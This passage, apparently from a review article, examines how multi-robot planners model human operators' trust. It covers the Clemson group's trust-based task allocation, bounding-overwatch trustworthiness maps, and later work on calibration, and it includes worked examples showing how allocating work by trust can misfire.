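The mission also provides almost no evidence about human trust. Every 35 steps, the system asked the operator whether trust in each robot had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, but the instructions specified the answers. The operator had to report a gain when a robot reached a destination or found an obstacle beside its path, and a loss when a robot had to change its path because of an obstacle or another robot. A model trained on these answers reflects the researchers' rules rather than the operator's opinion. Without these instructions, operators might well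 trust a robot more after seeing it detect and avoid an obstacle.

### When the computed trust is wrong

If the computed trust is higher than the operator's real trust, a robot may receive too many destinations or ask for shortcuts the operator doesn't want. Refusing takes little attention. The greater danger is that a busy operator accepts because the system made the suggestion, the kind of automation bias described earlier. If the computed trust is too low, a capable robot gets less work and may take a longer route even when the operator would gladly have helped.

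Even a perfect estimate of the operator's trust can lead to a bad plan, because the operator may trust the less reliable robot more. Suppose the operator's trust is 0.8 in robot A and 0.4 in robot B, but A gets through a gap at the first attempt 50% of the time and B 95%. Twelve destinations each lie behind a gap, and the system divides them in proportion to trust, so A gets eight and B gets four. On average, the robots get through 7.8 of the gaps at the first attempt. If A got four destinations and B got eight, they would get through 9.6.

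In both divisions, the theorem still guarantees that the robots will reach every destination if its assumptions hold. The errors delay the robots and increase the number of close calls. They would make the mission fail if it had a deadline, so a designer who needs a deadline has to verify separately that the robots will meet it.

An estimate of each robot's actual success rate seems a better basis for dividing the work than the operator's trust. Trust is more useful for predicting whether the operator will accept a request for help.

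### Learning trust from operators

The Clemson group's later models rely more on data. Wang's Air Force report describes a model trained separately on each user's experiences, and an extension that accounts for correlations in trust between neighbouring robots. The group also ran experiments, including a simulated drone search, in which people supervised several robots. One account reports that the model predicted people's interventions with 72.2% accuracy, and a later one reports 86.5% accuracy in predicting their interactions with the robots.

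These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often people intervened. If they left the robots alone 75% of the time, always predicting "no intervention" would be more accurate than 72.2%.

*Human-Robot Trust Integrated Task Allocation and Symbolic Motion planning* (Liao, Wang and Zheng, 2018) also gives trust a larger role in planning. It attaches the operator's total trust in the robots involved to each step of a possible plan, then searches for the plan with the most trust. A total can hide a robot the operator barely trusts. For example, trust values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 add up to 2.1, the same as three values of 0.7.

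The group then turned to bounding overwatch, a military manoeuvre in which some vehicles advance while others cover them. Zheng, Smereka and colleagues (2022) compute trust from how easily robots can cross the terrain and what they can see from it. These are facts about the robots and the ground, so the result is an estimate of trustworthiness rather than trust. A companion paper, *Bayesian Optimization based Trustworthiness Model for Multi-robot Bounding Overwatch*, scores how well each robot can protect its teammates and turns the scores into a map for choosing a path. The researchers demonstrated this method in simulation.

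*Multi-Robot Symbolic Task and Motion Planning Leveraging Human Trust Models* (Zheng, 2022) models how the environment affects the operator's trust. Because people can answer only a limited number of questions about trust, the method uses Bayesian optimisation to choose trials that should be especially informative about the model's constants. A learning algorithm then searches for the "most trustworthy" plan, using a reward that combines the temporal-logic task with the trust model. However, the plan people trust most is the most trustworthy one only if their trust is well calibrated.

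Automotive Research Center's *Trust-Calibrated Meta-Learning for Adaptive Multi-Robot Motion Planning under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wang's plan for a later project starting in 2024, states that the earlier search for paths with the most trust "may lead to the overtrust situation". It proposes to calibrate trust in both directions by giving people feedback about the robots' trustworthiness and the situation, but as a plan it does not show that the method works.

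### How robot planners represent people in 2026

Wang's approach is unusual in quantifying the operator's trust. In *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that methods for dividing work among several people and several robots rarely include trust.

Robot planners more often represent people by what they ask for and where they are. In their 2026 survey, Tumova and colleagues explain how to specify a robot's task, and mention requests the robot must respond to and a safe distance it must keep from people. "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" is a basic statement whose truth depends on the movements of both. People also supply the specification, by writing it, sometimes in ordinary language, or by demonstrating good behaviour. None of this requires modelling what people believe about the robot, but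 temporal logic allows such a model, and Yu and colleagues include trust in their formulas.

Quartey (2026) uses the word "trusted" differently in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a Brown University dissertation about robots that combine learned skills with explicit planning. Quartey bases trust on whether the robot understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality, rather than on how much the user trusts the robot.

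A different system addresses each question. The first turns an instruction into explicit task constraints that the user can inspect. The second learns skills that predict their own effects, so the robot can monitor its progress and replan. The third updates the robot's model of a scene after the robot moves things. In the terms used here, these systems help make a robot trustworthy and give people evidence of whether it is.

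That evidence could improve calibration without any estimate of trust. Suppose a user tells a robot to take a book to the sofa without crossing a wet floor, and the robot's list of constraints omits the wet floor. If the user reads the list, they can correct the mistake before the robot moves. But a user who already over-trusts the robot may approve the list without reading it, and a robot with no model of trust cannot anticipate this.
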